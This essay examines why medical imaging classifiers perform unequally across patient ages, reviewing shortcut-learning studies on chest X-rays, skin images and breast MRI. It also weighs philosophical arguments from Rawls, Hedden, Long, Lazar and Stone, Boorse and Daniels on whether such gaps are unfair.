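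1. Measure how much age information an ordinary classifier carries. The researchers froze its internal settings and trained a simple add-on to estimate age from its internal features. The estimates were wrong by 11.9 years on average. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a program built to estimate age had an error of 6.4.
2. Measure how steadily sensitivity and the false positive rate rise or fall with age. A score of 0 means no steady trend. Ordinary classifiers for effusion and two other findings scored between 0.01 and 0.02, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 11% to 22% per decade of age.
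3. Train many versions of the classifier with a second output that estimates age. A setting determines whether training pushes the shared features to carry more age information or less. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five models with each, making 125.
4. Check whether the versions with less age information also have a weaker trend with age. If they do, the age information is contributing to the unequal performance.

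To see whether the test worked, Brown and colleagues created two altered versions of the data by leaving out some patients. In one, patients with effusion were much older than those without it, which should encourage a model to use age as a shortcut. In the other, the two groups' ages matched. A negative correlation in the table means that the worse a model was at estimating age, the more equal its performance was across ages.

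| Data | How much older patients with effusion were, on average | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.882 |
| Altered to encourage a shortcut | 11.2 years | −0.668 | 0.901 |
| Ages matched | About the same age | 0.116 (not significant) | 0.883 |

The test gave the expected results. It also detected a weak shortcut in the original data, where the age difference was small. The classifiers with the strongest shortcut had the highest AUC, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would have preferred them.

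Age information in a model wasn't enough to cause a performance gap between ages. Brown and colleagues compared models that could estimate age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on the age-matched data, and by 47% per decade in models trained on the altered data, in which patients with effusion were older. This agrees with the earlier finding by Glocker and colleagues that a classifier can contain information about a patient's group without using it.

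For effusion, the steady trend with age nearly disappeared after the researchers matched the ages, with no loss of AUC. This is some of the best evidence that an age gap was avoidable. But the measure detects only a steady rise or fall, so a pattern like the one Rafferty and Rajan found, with the best results in middle age, could score close to zero.

The test gave a different result for acne in skin photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, the model encoded a lot of age information, and it was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients. But the correlation was only −0.177 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Other explanations they mention include that a condition may look different, or be labeled less reliably, in some groups.

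The correlation that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion was −0.224, only slightly stronger than the −0.177 for acne, which was not significant. Significance depends partly on how many models the researchers train, and about two dozen more models with the same pattern would have made the acne result significant too.

The test alone also can't establish whether using age is wrong. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of age that harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. In the original data, versions of the model with less age information were slightly fairer but somewhat less accurate overall. Hospitals might therefore disagree about whether that information is a shortcut or a useful risk factor.

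### Age information and missed disease

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. They varied the training method, the finding to detect and the patient characteristic across which they wanted the classifier to be fair. For age, they compared how often classifiers missed disease in patients aged 18 to 40 and in those aged 80 to 100. After ordinary training, the two rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

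Yang and colleagues found a gap of 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80 for retinal disease in eye photographs, but gaps of less than 2 points in skin images. The skin images came from the same archive that Raumanns and colleagues used, but the two teams selected different images. Yang and colleagues also left out patients over 80 and measured missed disease at a single threshold, while Raumanns and colleagues measured AUC. Whether this archive shows an age gap seems to depend heavily on these choices.

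On chest X-rays, the classifiers that carried more age information had larger gaps in performance between age groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers were using age as a shortcut.

Legitimate use of age would produce the same pattern. In the blood marker example where disease was more common in older patients, the best model that used age missed a larger share of sick young patients than of sick older ones, while a model that ignored age had no gap. Models for such a disease that relied more on age would have larger gaps, even if they all used it correctly.

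One of their results for "no finding" also fits this reading. Classifiers with smaller age gaps in missed disease tended to have larger age gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85), so some of the age information was probably making the predicted risks more accurate.

Yang and colleagues also tried to rule out prevalence as the cause by selecting test patients so that disease was equally common in every group. Some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so they concluded that other differences must contribute. This check is limited because removing healthy patients from a test set doesn't change the share of sick patients that a classifier catches at a given threshold. If a classifier learned in training to give young people lower scores because fewer of them were sick, it would still miss a larger share of sick young people than of sick older people.

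The researchers then retrained the classifiers with methods designed to reduce the gaps. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Some of the retrained classifiers closed it almost completely with a similar AUC, as long as the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients.

### Does the gap stay the same at other hospitals?

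The corrections were much less dependable on X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the classifiers on five other collections and compared each classifier's gap in Boston with its gap on the new images, for 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, such as effusion and age. In five combinations, classifiers with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the two gaps were only weakly related. A classifier's AUC in Boston was a much more reliable guide to its AUC elsewhere.

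Age gaps sometimes carried over from Boston to other places. For effusion, the correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98. Across the researchers' 42 comparisons, though, choosing the classifier that contained the least information about patients' characteristics led, on average, to a smaller gap in a new place than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

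A gap can appear when a classifier is used at a new hospital because the move affects its accuracy more for one group than another. One classifier trained on Stanford's X-rays had almost no gap between women and men at Stanford. On the Boston images, the share of sick patients it labelled healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, used this kind of variation to test a biological explanation. Classifiers sometimes do worse on women's chest X-rays even when trained only on X-rays of women. One proposed reason is that breast tissue partly hides the lungs. Weng and colleagues reasoned that, if this were the cause, the gap for a given disease should be similar in every collection.

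Researchers trained classifiers on the NIH and Stanford collections, using training data with no women, half women or only women, and repeated each experiment with ten different divisions of the data. Whatever the training mix, the classifiers performed better at detecting a collapsed lung for men in the NIH collection and for women in the Stanford collection.

Two more tests counted against the breast tissue explanation. In the first, the researchers cut off the bottom two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them didn't close. In the second, they took classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung on each collection and tested them on images from the other. A large gap appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the classifier was trained on, so something about those images or their labels probably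 caused it.

Weng and colleagues found signs that labelling errors might contribute to the sex gaps. They used one X-ray per patient, and classifiers did considerably better when they chose an image with a disease label, if the patient had one, than when they chose at random. This suggests that many images labelled "no finding" did show disease. The effect was stronger in the NIH collection. They concluded that features of the datasets, most of them still unidentified, were the main cause of the sex gaps.

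These results make it hard to argue that anatomy is the main reason for the gap, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Breast tissue might make women's X-rays slightly harder to read everywhere, and the gap could still change between collections if bad labels or sicker patients push it in the other direction at some hospitals. Cropping also removed part of the lungs, which could have affected the two sexes differently.

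In Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray results, the age group with the lowest AUC differed between collections, which suggests that the collections themselves matter a great deal. The MAMA-MIA scans come from four sources, and the age gap in the machine outlines remained after Parikh and colleagues adjusted for source. But the size of the gap varied significantly between sources, which is hard to explain by age-related biology alone.

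Skin images give the biological explanation more support. Raumanns and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, labelled by biopsy. Performance fell overall, but patients aged 50 or under again did best. The four older bands had similar results, so the decline with each older band largely disappeared. The youngest band covered the same wide age range as before and could have had the same advantage.

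### Does a gap that survives balancing have to be biological?

Balancing training data by age changes only how many patients of each age a model learns from. The inputs, labels and type of model stay the same, and any of them could cause a gap to persist. Parikh and colleagues nevertheless call the gap in breast MRI "intrinsic" because it remained after balanced training. Raumanns and colleagues similarly reason that factors such as biological differences must be driving the decline in performance with age, since it persists in balanced data.

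The number of patients may still be part of the problem. If disease looks more varied in one age group, a model needs more examples from that group to learn it equally well. Suppose a model with unlimited data would be wrong for 10% of patients at any age. Suppose also that disease is more varied in the young, so that limited data adds an error, in percentage points, of 4,000 divided by the number of young patients for the young, and 2,000 divided by the number of old patients for the old.

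| Patients from each age group | Error in the old | Error in the young | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| 4,000 | 10.5% | 11% | 0.5 points |

With 400 patients from each group, the data are balanced, but there is still a 5-point gap, entirely because there is too little data. The same could be true of the breast MRI study, which had only 349 women in each group. Tumour volume also varied 70% more in the youngest women than in the oldest.

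A model's inputs affect its accuracy because a disease may be harder to see in one kind of image than in another. A breast MRI examination takes a series of images as a contrast dye spreads through the tissue, but Parikh and colleagues gave their models only one of them. If the others show the edge of a young woman's tumour more clearly, part of the accuracy gap comes from using a single image. Similarly, in the earlier blood marker example, adding a second marker removed an error that had seemed irreducible.

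Having equal numbers of patients in each group also doesn't make the labels equally accurate. A different type of model might do better on the group with worse results, but Raumanns and colleagues used the same underlying network design for all three training methods they compared, and Parikh and colleagues also used only one design.

An experiment is more informative when it closes a gap than when it doesn't. If matching the ages in the training data removes a trend with age, as it nearly did for effusion, the trend was avoidable. If a gap remains, the researchers have learned only that this change wasn't enough.

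Researchers could better test a biological cause by measuring it. For breast MRI, they could record each woman's breast density and compare the classifier's accuracy for younger and older women with the same density. If the accuracy gap disappeared, density would be a plausible cause. Otherwise, they would have to look for another. They could also keep adding young women's scans to the training data, well beyond equal numbers, to see whether the gap levels off or continues to shrink.

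## If a gap reflects a genuine clinical difference, is it therefore fair?

Suppose researchers measured breast density in the MRI study and found that it explained the whole accuracy gap between younger and older women. The gap would then have a clinical cause, but that alone wouldn't make it fair. Hospitals choose which scans to use, and funders choose which ones to improve, so people may still be responsible for how badly a natural difference affects patients. A clinical cause does weaken the common complaint that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

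By contrast, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) write in *What makes clinical machine learning fair* that some gaps come from patients' clinical or biological characteristics and are not unfair. They advise developers to ask clinicians which gaps are of this kind, then document them or restrict the model's use instead of trying to correct them. But a hospital that stops using a classifier on younger women must still offer them an alternative, which could also be unfairly poor.

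### The argument from natural difference

A similar argument is well known in public health. Margaret Whitehead's *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (1992) separates inevitable differences in health from unnecessary and unfair ones. Whitehead counts a difference as an inequity only if it is avoidable, unnecessary and unfair, and natural biological variation normally doesn't qualify. Applied to a classifier, the argument would be:

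1. A difference between groups is unjust only if someone could avoid it.
2. Nobody can avoid the effects of natural biological differences.
3. This classifier's age gap is an effect of natural biological differences.
4. The gap is therefore not unjust.

The second premise conflates "natural" with "unavoidable". Most people naturally find it harder to focus on close objects in middle age, but reading glasses correct this. D-dimer also rises naturally with age, and doctors reduced the effect of this rise by changing a cut-off. Some harms caused by people, however, can no longer be undone. If an employer exposed a man to asbestos, the resulting scars may make his chest X-ray permanently harder to read.

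The same man's scarred lungs cast doubt on the third premise, because the scars are a genuine clinical difference but not a natural one. Showing that a difference is clinical doesn't show what caused it. Pfohl and colleagues make a similar point about race and ethnicity, where unequal exposure to social causes of ill health produces real differences in the data.

The argument also applies a claim about differences in health to differences in health care. It isn't unfair in itself that an 80-year-old has older lungs than a 30-year-old. But how well her hospital reads her X-ray is part of the quality of her care, which Whitehead treats separately and says should be equal for all. Ferrante and Echeveste similarly say that a diagnostic program that works better for adults than for children can be seen as unfair because it gives the two groups different standards of care.

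Someone who thinks the gap is fair could reply that equal quality means equal skill and effort, not equal results. A surgeon who takes the same care with every patient will still lose more of the frail ones. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the effort was equal, and a clinical cause for the gap doesn't establish that. The developers might have spent years refining the classifier for patients whose disease is easy to see and little time on the others.

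Equal results don't prove equal care either. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that people with poor access to medicine tend to have more advanced disease by the time they are scanned, and advanced disease can be easier to detect. If doctors referred old patients late, a classifier could be equally sensitive at every age partly because the delay had made those patients' disease easier to detect.

### Who could avoid the gap, and at what cost?

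Whether a gap is avoidable depends on who is trying to avoid it. A developer who has only one MRI image per patient may be unable to improve the result. The hospital could pay for a longer scan, and a research funder could pay for a better one. So even when a developer calls a gap unavoidable, the hospital or the funder may be able to avoid it.

Whether a gap can be avoided also depends on past research. Before anyone had tested an age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off, the test's low specificity in old age could have seemed unavoidable. If funders neglect a group, nobody discovers how to serve it better, and its poor results then look inevitable. Calling every gap that is unavoidable today fair would therefore excuse the neglect too.

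*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) describes a case involving race and income. Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from X-rays using a scale developed in a White British population around the 1960s. Black and poorer patients in the United States report more knee pain than others, and most of this difference remains among patients with the same grade. Pierson and colleagues trained a program on X-rays and patients' own reports of pain, using a more diverse group of patients, and it accounted for much more of the difference than the scale did. The X-rays contained useful information that the scale didn't capture, so causes outside the knee, such as stress, may explain less of the extra pain than comparing grades would suggest.

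Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, recommends a similar remedy in hiring, lending and college admissions. Uncertainty causes errors in every group, but the kind of error differs. Qualified people are typically more likely to be wrongly rejected if they belong to a group with lower average outcomes, much as a classifier can miss more of the cases in an age group where the disease is rare. Reich argues that leaving group membership out of the data doesn't correct this, and looks instead at what decision-makers can achieve by collecting more data. In medicine, that could mean a further test for the patients whose results are least certain, like the second blood marker in the earlier example.

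No health service can pay for every possible improvement, so whether a gap is "avoidable" should depend on whether the service is as willing to spend on one group as on another for a similar benefit. Suppose a second blood test costs $20, and giving it to 1,000 old patients finds 10 serious cases that the first test missed. Each extra case costs $2,000 to find. If the service already pays $5,000 to find an equally treatable case in a younger patient, it can't defend the gap by saying that old people's disease is harder to detect. It would need some other reason for spending less on them, such as a smaller expected benefit from treatment, and it would have to defend that reason on moral grounds.

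### Can nature be unjust?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that the natural distribution of talents and starting points is "neither just nor unjust", and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. On this view, dense breast tissue is not an injustice, but a health service might still act unjustly if it knew mammograms missed more tumours in women with dense tissue and had an affordable second scan but didn't offer it.

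This reply doesn't apply directly to a classifier. Rawls was mainly concerned with a society's major institutions, so his theory fits a national health system's rules better than one hospital's choice of software. He also set serious illness aside by assuming that citizens function within a normal range throughout their lives. Later philosophers extended the theory to health care, but their versions don't settle whether a just institution would aim for equal accuracy, equal spending or the best possible result for the worst-served group.

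Luck egalitarians go further and say that natural disadvantage can itself be unjust. In *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010), Shlomi Segall argues that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others because of something they couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid. Nobody can reasonably be expected to avoid dense breast tissue or old age. If either makes a missed diagnosis more likely, the resulting disadvantage is unjust on this view, even if everyone behaved well.

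Many people think an injustice needs someone who commits it, so they would call a missed tumour in a well-run clinic bad luck rather than an injustice. A luck egalitarian can answer that other people could often share the burden by paying for a better scan. But then much of the complaint is about how society responds to bad luck, which is close to Rawls's position.

Another difficulty is levelling down. If inequality is unjust in itself, making the classifier less accurate for the better-served patients removes an injustice. Luck egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so the change would be better in one respect but much worse overall. They must also decide whether to compare people at one moment or over their whole lives, because most people are young and later old.

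Rawls and Segall disagree about whether a natural difference can be unjust, but under either theory, a health service cannot settle whether a gap is fair just by showing that the difference is natural.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The complaint so far has been that someone could have done better for a group of patients. Some critics make the simpler complaint that a classifier is unfair if it makes more mistakes for one group than for another. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tries to refute this with a thought experiment about coin flips.

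Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. A program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
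| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The program makes twice as many mistakes in room B, although it treats every coin alike and no other program could do better. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration by group. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, because the program is perfectly fair and fails them all. The coins in room B are like the borderline X-rays in the earlier example, which even the best possible model often got wrong.

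Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, measurable by tossing it repeatedly, whereas a patient's risk is estimated from data about other people. Researchers might follow 1,000 people aged 50 for ten years and assign the share who die of cancer as the risk for every similar 50-year-old. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by data about others may conflict with a right to be treated as an individual. Such predictions might therefore have to meet extra conditions, possibly including equalized odds. They claim only that the coin example can't rule out equalized odds as a requirement, not that they have proved it necessary.

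Hedden has a second version of the case that seems to avoid this objection. An ordinary, well-calibrated program uses data about other people to predict which borrowers will fail to repay a loan, and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The program's error rates may still differ between the rooms, but it doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of the room they are in.

A more serious difference is that rooms don't affect coins, whereas age affects people's bodies and how doctors treat them. Hedden acknowledges that real social groups differ in this way. The coins also can't be predicted any better, while a patient given a 60% risk of a tumour either already has one or doesn't, so a better test might reduce the uncertainty. Hedden shows that a higher error rate doesn't prove unfairness, but accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of it. A hospital would therefore need to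 know much more before concluding that its own gap was as fair as room B's.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) asks whether the people with the higher error rate have anything to complain about. He argues mainly against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but says similar arguments apply to missed cases. In his example, a teacher marks essays from two classes, and each essay deserves either an A or a B. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

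| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Essays that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to essays that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A essays given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in class 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that A students in his class were four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his class, because a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either one. The general argument has three premises:

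1. A higher false positive rate doesn't give members of a group a reason to wish they belonged to another group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint of unfair procedure.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

The first premise is the easiest to challenge in medicine. Chance aside, the rates of 10% and 40% could arise in two ways. The teacher may have marked the classes differently, which would give Filbert a reason to switch. Or the A essays in class 2 may have looked weaker than those in class 1. Filbert's essay would then have looked just as weak in class 1, so switching wouldn't have helped him.

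Unlike Filbert, an 80-year-old with pneumonia has a reason to wish she belonged to the younger group. Her age affects how the infection looks on her X-ray, and if she were 40, the same infection might have been obvious. Long's first premise therefore fails when a disease presents differently at different ages. The premise is more plausible when the classifier ignores age and a given image indicates the same risk at every age.

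Long could answer that she is really objecting to the poor information in her X-ray, and that the unequal error rates are only a result of it. He accepts that people may object to a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, even if its scores are well calibrated. Her complaint about the age gap would then depend on whether the inaccuracy is avoidable, which equal error rates would neither prove nor disprove.

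### Fair thresholds

Instead of equal error rates, Long asks for thresholds that give proper weight to each patient's interests. In the simplest version, a doctor assigns a value to each of the four possible results and acts when the patient's risk is above:

threshold = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

TN is the value of correctly clearing a healthy patient, FP of a false alarm, TP of correctly flagging a sick patient, and FN of missing one. Suppose correct results are worth 0, a false alarm −1 and a missed case −9. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a needless scan does twice as much harm to frail old patients, perhaps because the dye can damage their kidneys, their threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%.

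The higher threshold would make the classifier miss more disease in frail patients and might widen the age gap. The threshold could still be fair on Long's view, because it accounts for how errors affect those patients. Lowering it only to make the error rates match would do them more harm than good.

Long considers calibration necessary for fairness once the thresholds are right, because a miscalibrated score in effect changes the threshold. QRISK3, for example, overestimates older people's risk. If a stated risk of 10% really meant 7% for them, doctors who offered statins at 10% would unintentionally treat older people at a lower real risk than younger ones. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees that calibration is necessary. He argues that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration always means unfair bias, and he sees no reason to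 judge algorithms differently.

Calibration is not enough to make a classifier fair. A score that gave every 80-year-old the average risk for that age would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell which of two 80-year-olds is at higher risk.

### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a model's performance can be unjust regardless of what decisions people make with it. By their principle, a model is unjust if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups could be improved without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. Suppose retraining would raise sensitivity from 60% to 70% in a disadvantaged group and lower it from 85% to 84% in everyone else. Keeping the old model would probably be unjust, even though retraining would still leave a gap of 14 percentage points.

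They argue that in unjust societies, medical research, sensors and official statistics tend to be designed around advantaged people, so these work less well for other people, which helps keep those people disadvantaged. They conclude that developers have reason to prioritize disadvantaged groups, both to help repair past injustice and to avoid adding to it.

Lazar and Stone judge how bad a gap is by how far the poor performance was avoidable. An innocent statistical cause, such as a larger share of borderline cases, makes the injustice less serious, and an objectionable cause makes it worse. A clinical explanation would therefore help a developer's case, but it wouldn't always excuse the gap completely. For example, if a modest change to the model would get old patients diagnosed earlier, the developer couldn't justify leaving the model alone just because the disease is naturally harder to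 detect in old patients.

They agree with Hedden that there is no injustice in the rooms example, where the gap has an innocent statistical cause, nobody has suffered background injustice and nothing is at stake. But they think the case starts to look less fair if the predictions bring benefits and burdens over many rounds. Hedden considers a version with payoffs and sees no unfairness in that either. This part of the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions, which the example can't resolve.

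Lazar and Stone's principle is most open to two objections. First, it protects only systematically disadvantaged groups, so it applies to an age gap only if the worse-served age group is one. Second, it places the injustice in the model itself, and it is hard to say whom an inaccurate model wrongs if nobody uses it. They reply to the second objection that people often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it. That justification would be circular if the prediction could be judged only by the decisions it led to.

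The theory may also be incomplete. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that track patterns of crime. Both spread their harms unevenly in an unjust society, yet they seem morally different. The paper argues that neither predictive justice nor statistical and causal theories of fairness can fully explain why.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to about gaps with a clinical cause. Long accepts that people can object to needless error, and Lazar and Stone care most about underperformance that developers could have avoided. They disagree more about whether a disadvantaged group should have priority when improving its results makes the classifier somewhat less accurate for others.

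### The classifier or the final diagnosis?

Grote and Keeling argue that fairness in medicine should be judged by the final decision, so a patient has a fairness complaint only if that decision is unfair. A classifier usually advises a doctor, and the doctor's diagnosis is what affects the patient.

Suppose a classifier finds 80% of pneumonia cases in young patients and 60% in old ones. If the hospital gives a CT scan to every old patient the classifier clears, and the scan finds 90% of the missed cases, the hospital will detect 96% of pneumonia cases in old patients. The classifier is still less accurate for old patients, but those with pneumonia are now more likely than young ones to have it diagnosed, though many old patients without pneumonia are scanned too.

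A classifier can also be equally sensitive at both ages and still leave old patients badly served. Suppose another classifier finds 80% of pneumonia cases in both young and old patients, but doctors act on 95% of its correct warnings in the young and 70% in the old, because they attribute the shadows in old patients to ageing. The hospital then treats 76% of the young patients with pneumonia and 56% of the old.

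This approach depends on whether doctors can correct the classifier's mistakes. Grote and Keeling cite evidence that inexperienced clinicians tend to rely too much on algorithms, and note that doctors often can't see how an algorithm reached its answer. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists' accuracy differed more between patients' age groups than the model's did, so they might not have caught its errors in old patients. If a hospital defends an inaccurate classifier by saying that doctors make the final decision, it should measure how accurate those decisions are at each age.

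In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling distinguish three meanings of bias. In the formal sense, a program is biased against any group for which it is less accurate. The substantive sense concerns why it is less accurate, such as too few patients from that group in the data, prejudiced treatment in the past or a badly chosen target for prediction. The normative sense concerns whether the bias is morally objectionable. They imagine a program that is less accurate for golfers, and say that this may be a flaw without being a moral wrong, because playing golf isn't morally relevant in the way that race is.

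A clinical cause helps explain why a gap exists but doesn't settle whether the gap is fair. A golfer whose cancer goes undetected because of an error the developers could easily have fixed can object to poor care, whether or not golfers as a group have suffered an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this a non-comparative complaint.

### Is "genuine clinical difference" a purely factual category?

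All these arguments depend on doctors being able to establish which differences are clinical before they ask what is fair. That is harder when a disease is defined differently at different ages.

Christopher Boorse's "Health as a Theoretical Concept" (1977) gives the best-known case for treating health as a matter of fact. Boorse holds that a body part functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction at least as efficiently as is typical for people of the same sex and age group, which he calls the reference class. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. Being unable to walk isn't a disease in a baby, because babies typically can't walk. We can identify functions from biology and typical levels from statistics, so the definition seems to need no judgement about what is good. Boorse accepts that the exact cut-off for "below typical" is a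 convention.

Elselijn Kingma's "What Is It to Be Healthy?" (2007) challenges Boorse's choice of reference classes. If doctors compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, a damaged liver could count as normal. Boorse therefore needs a reason to group people by age and sex but not by drinking habits. Kingma argues that biological and statistical facts alone can't justify this choice, so it depends on a prior judgement about which differences are compatible with health.

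A defender of Boorse can say that children and adults differ in biological design, as do women and men, while drinkers and non-drinkers don't. This argument works well for babies but is less convincing for old age, because it isn't clear that the decline of an 80-year-old's organs is part of any design.

Chronic kidney disease shows why the dispute matters for classifiers. The standard definition includes anyone, of any age, whose kidneys filter less than 60 millilitres of blood per minute, adjusted for body size, for more than three months. Kidney function usually declines with age, so many old people meet this definition. In 2019, some kidney specialists, including Pierre Delanaye, proposed lowering the limit to 45 for people over 65 with no other sign of kidney damage.

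Suppose a program screens 1,000 people aged 40 and 1,000 aged 75 for the disease, and treats people with the same kidney function alike at both ages.

| Kidney function | People aged 40 | People aged 75 | Share flagged at either age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 20 | 100 | 90% |
| 45 to 59 | 20 | 250 | 50% |
| 60 or more | 960 | 650 | 10% |

The next table shows the program's performance under each definition.

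| Definition of disease | Sensitivity at 40 | Sensitivity at 75 | Specificity at 40 | Specificity at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 at both ages | 70% | 61% | 90% | 90% |
| Below 60 at age 40, below 45 at age 75 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 79% |

Under the standard definition, the program misses more disease in older people. Under the age-relative definition, it misses much less disease in older people but gives them more false alarms. The patients' kidneys and the program's answers are the same in both cases, but the 250 older people with a kidney function of 45 to 59 count as sick under the standard definition and healthy under the age-relative one. A developer could adjust the program to suit the new definition, but would still have to choose a definition first.

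Medical facts can inform that choice. Supporters of the lower limit point out that most old people with mildly reduced function will never have kidney failure, and that the diagnosis may worry them for no benefit. Opponents reply that reduced function still matters at 75, because it raises other health risks and doctors may need to lower the doses of some drugs. The two sides disagree partly about how to weigh these benefits and harms, so the size and direction of the age gap depend partly on a value judgement, even though the definition isn't arbitrary.

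A developer could predict an event, such as kidney failure within five years, instead of comparing people with others of their age. This would be a clearer target, but someone would still have to decide that kidney failure mattered more than, say, harm from a wrongly dosed drug.

A poorly fitting definition can also make a labelling problem look like a clinical difference. Hoche and colleagues built a model to warn of circulatory failure in intensive care. They had no direct record of the condition, so they defined it as low blood pressure combined with high lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so the definition could miss circulatory failure in them. An evaluator who found that the model performed worse for these patients might conclude that their illness was naturally harder to predict, when the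 definition caused the gap.

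## Is unequal accuracy by age a different moral problem from unequal accuracy by race or sex?

Unequal accuracy by age differs from unequal accuracy by race or sex because people age. Anyone who lives long enough will belong to both the better-served age group and the worse-served one, so an age gap need not leave anyone worse off than others over a whole life. Some philosophers think this makes unequal treatment by age easier to justify. Their argument works best for a deliberate, lasting trade-off between youth and old age, and few age gaps in classifiers are trade-offs of this kind.

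### The argument from whole lives

Suppose a group of people will have 100 cases of a disease while they are young and another 100 when they are old. A classifier that finds 90% of cases in the young and 70% in the old will find 160 of the 200. Any other group with the same number of cases at each age will get the same result if it uses the classifier for life. If the classifier instead finds 90% of cases in men and 70% in women, it will find 180 of every 200 cases in men and 140 of every 200 in women, and this difference will remain as they age.

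Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, calls this feature of age "complete-life neutrality". It matters if justice is mainly about how people fare over their whole lives rather than at any one moment. Complete-life neutrality does not mean that the disadvantages of age are only temporary. Gosseries points out that someone who loses a benefit at 60 and never gets it back may lose a great deal.

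Daniels (1983) develops the argument for health care in *Justice between Age Groups*. A long-lasting health system takes resources from people at one stage of life and returns them at another, so Daniels treats it as a kind of savings scheme. He asks how a prudent person would divide a lifetime's share of health care between the stages of her own life. He supposes that she doesn't know how old, healthy or rich she is, or what she wants from life, so that she can't favour her present age. She would then have to treat every stage as comparably important.

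One of Daniels's examples compares two ways to ration expensive life-extending treatments, such as dialysis. In the first, nobody over 70 can have these treatments, and the savings pay for more kinds of treatment for everyone younger. The second has no age limit, but the system can afford only one kind of treatment or must allocate several by lottery. He thinks, with some hesitation, that a prudent person would choose the age limit. She would gain a better chance of reaching a normal lifespan in return for a smaller chance of living beyond it. She might also spend some of the savings on help at home in old age.

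Rationing by race would differ from rationing by age because it would take from some people to benefit others who will never change places with them. Daniels quotes two economists who describe the old as "a minority group we can all hope to join".

### Would a prudent person accept an age gap?

Daniels's argument applies only when worse treatment at one age makes better treatment possible at another. Many age gaps bring no such benefit. For example, the extra scans that the fixed D-dimer cut-off caused for old patients did nothing for the young. If a developer could improve a classifier for old patients with little disadvantage to anyone else, a person planning her own care would want the improvement.

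Sometimes a developer has to trade accuracy in the young against accuracy in the old. Suppose one classifier would find 90% of cases in the young and 70% in the old, and another would do the reverse. If, of every 1,000 people born, 20 get the disease when young and 100 when old, the first classifier finds 18 young cases and 70 old ones, or 88 in total. The second finds 14 young cases and 90 old ones, or 104 in total.

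The first classifier finds 4 more cases in young patients, and the second finds 20 more in old patients. The second finds more cases overall, but diagnosing a young patient may save more years of life. If each case found adds 40 years for a young patient and 8 for an old one, the extra cases add 160 years under either classifier, so the two are equally good. If treatment gave old patients more than 8 years each, the second would be better. Prudence can therefore justify an age gap in accuracy, but because so much disease occurs in old age, that gap may favour the old.

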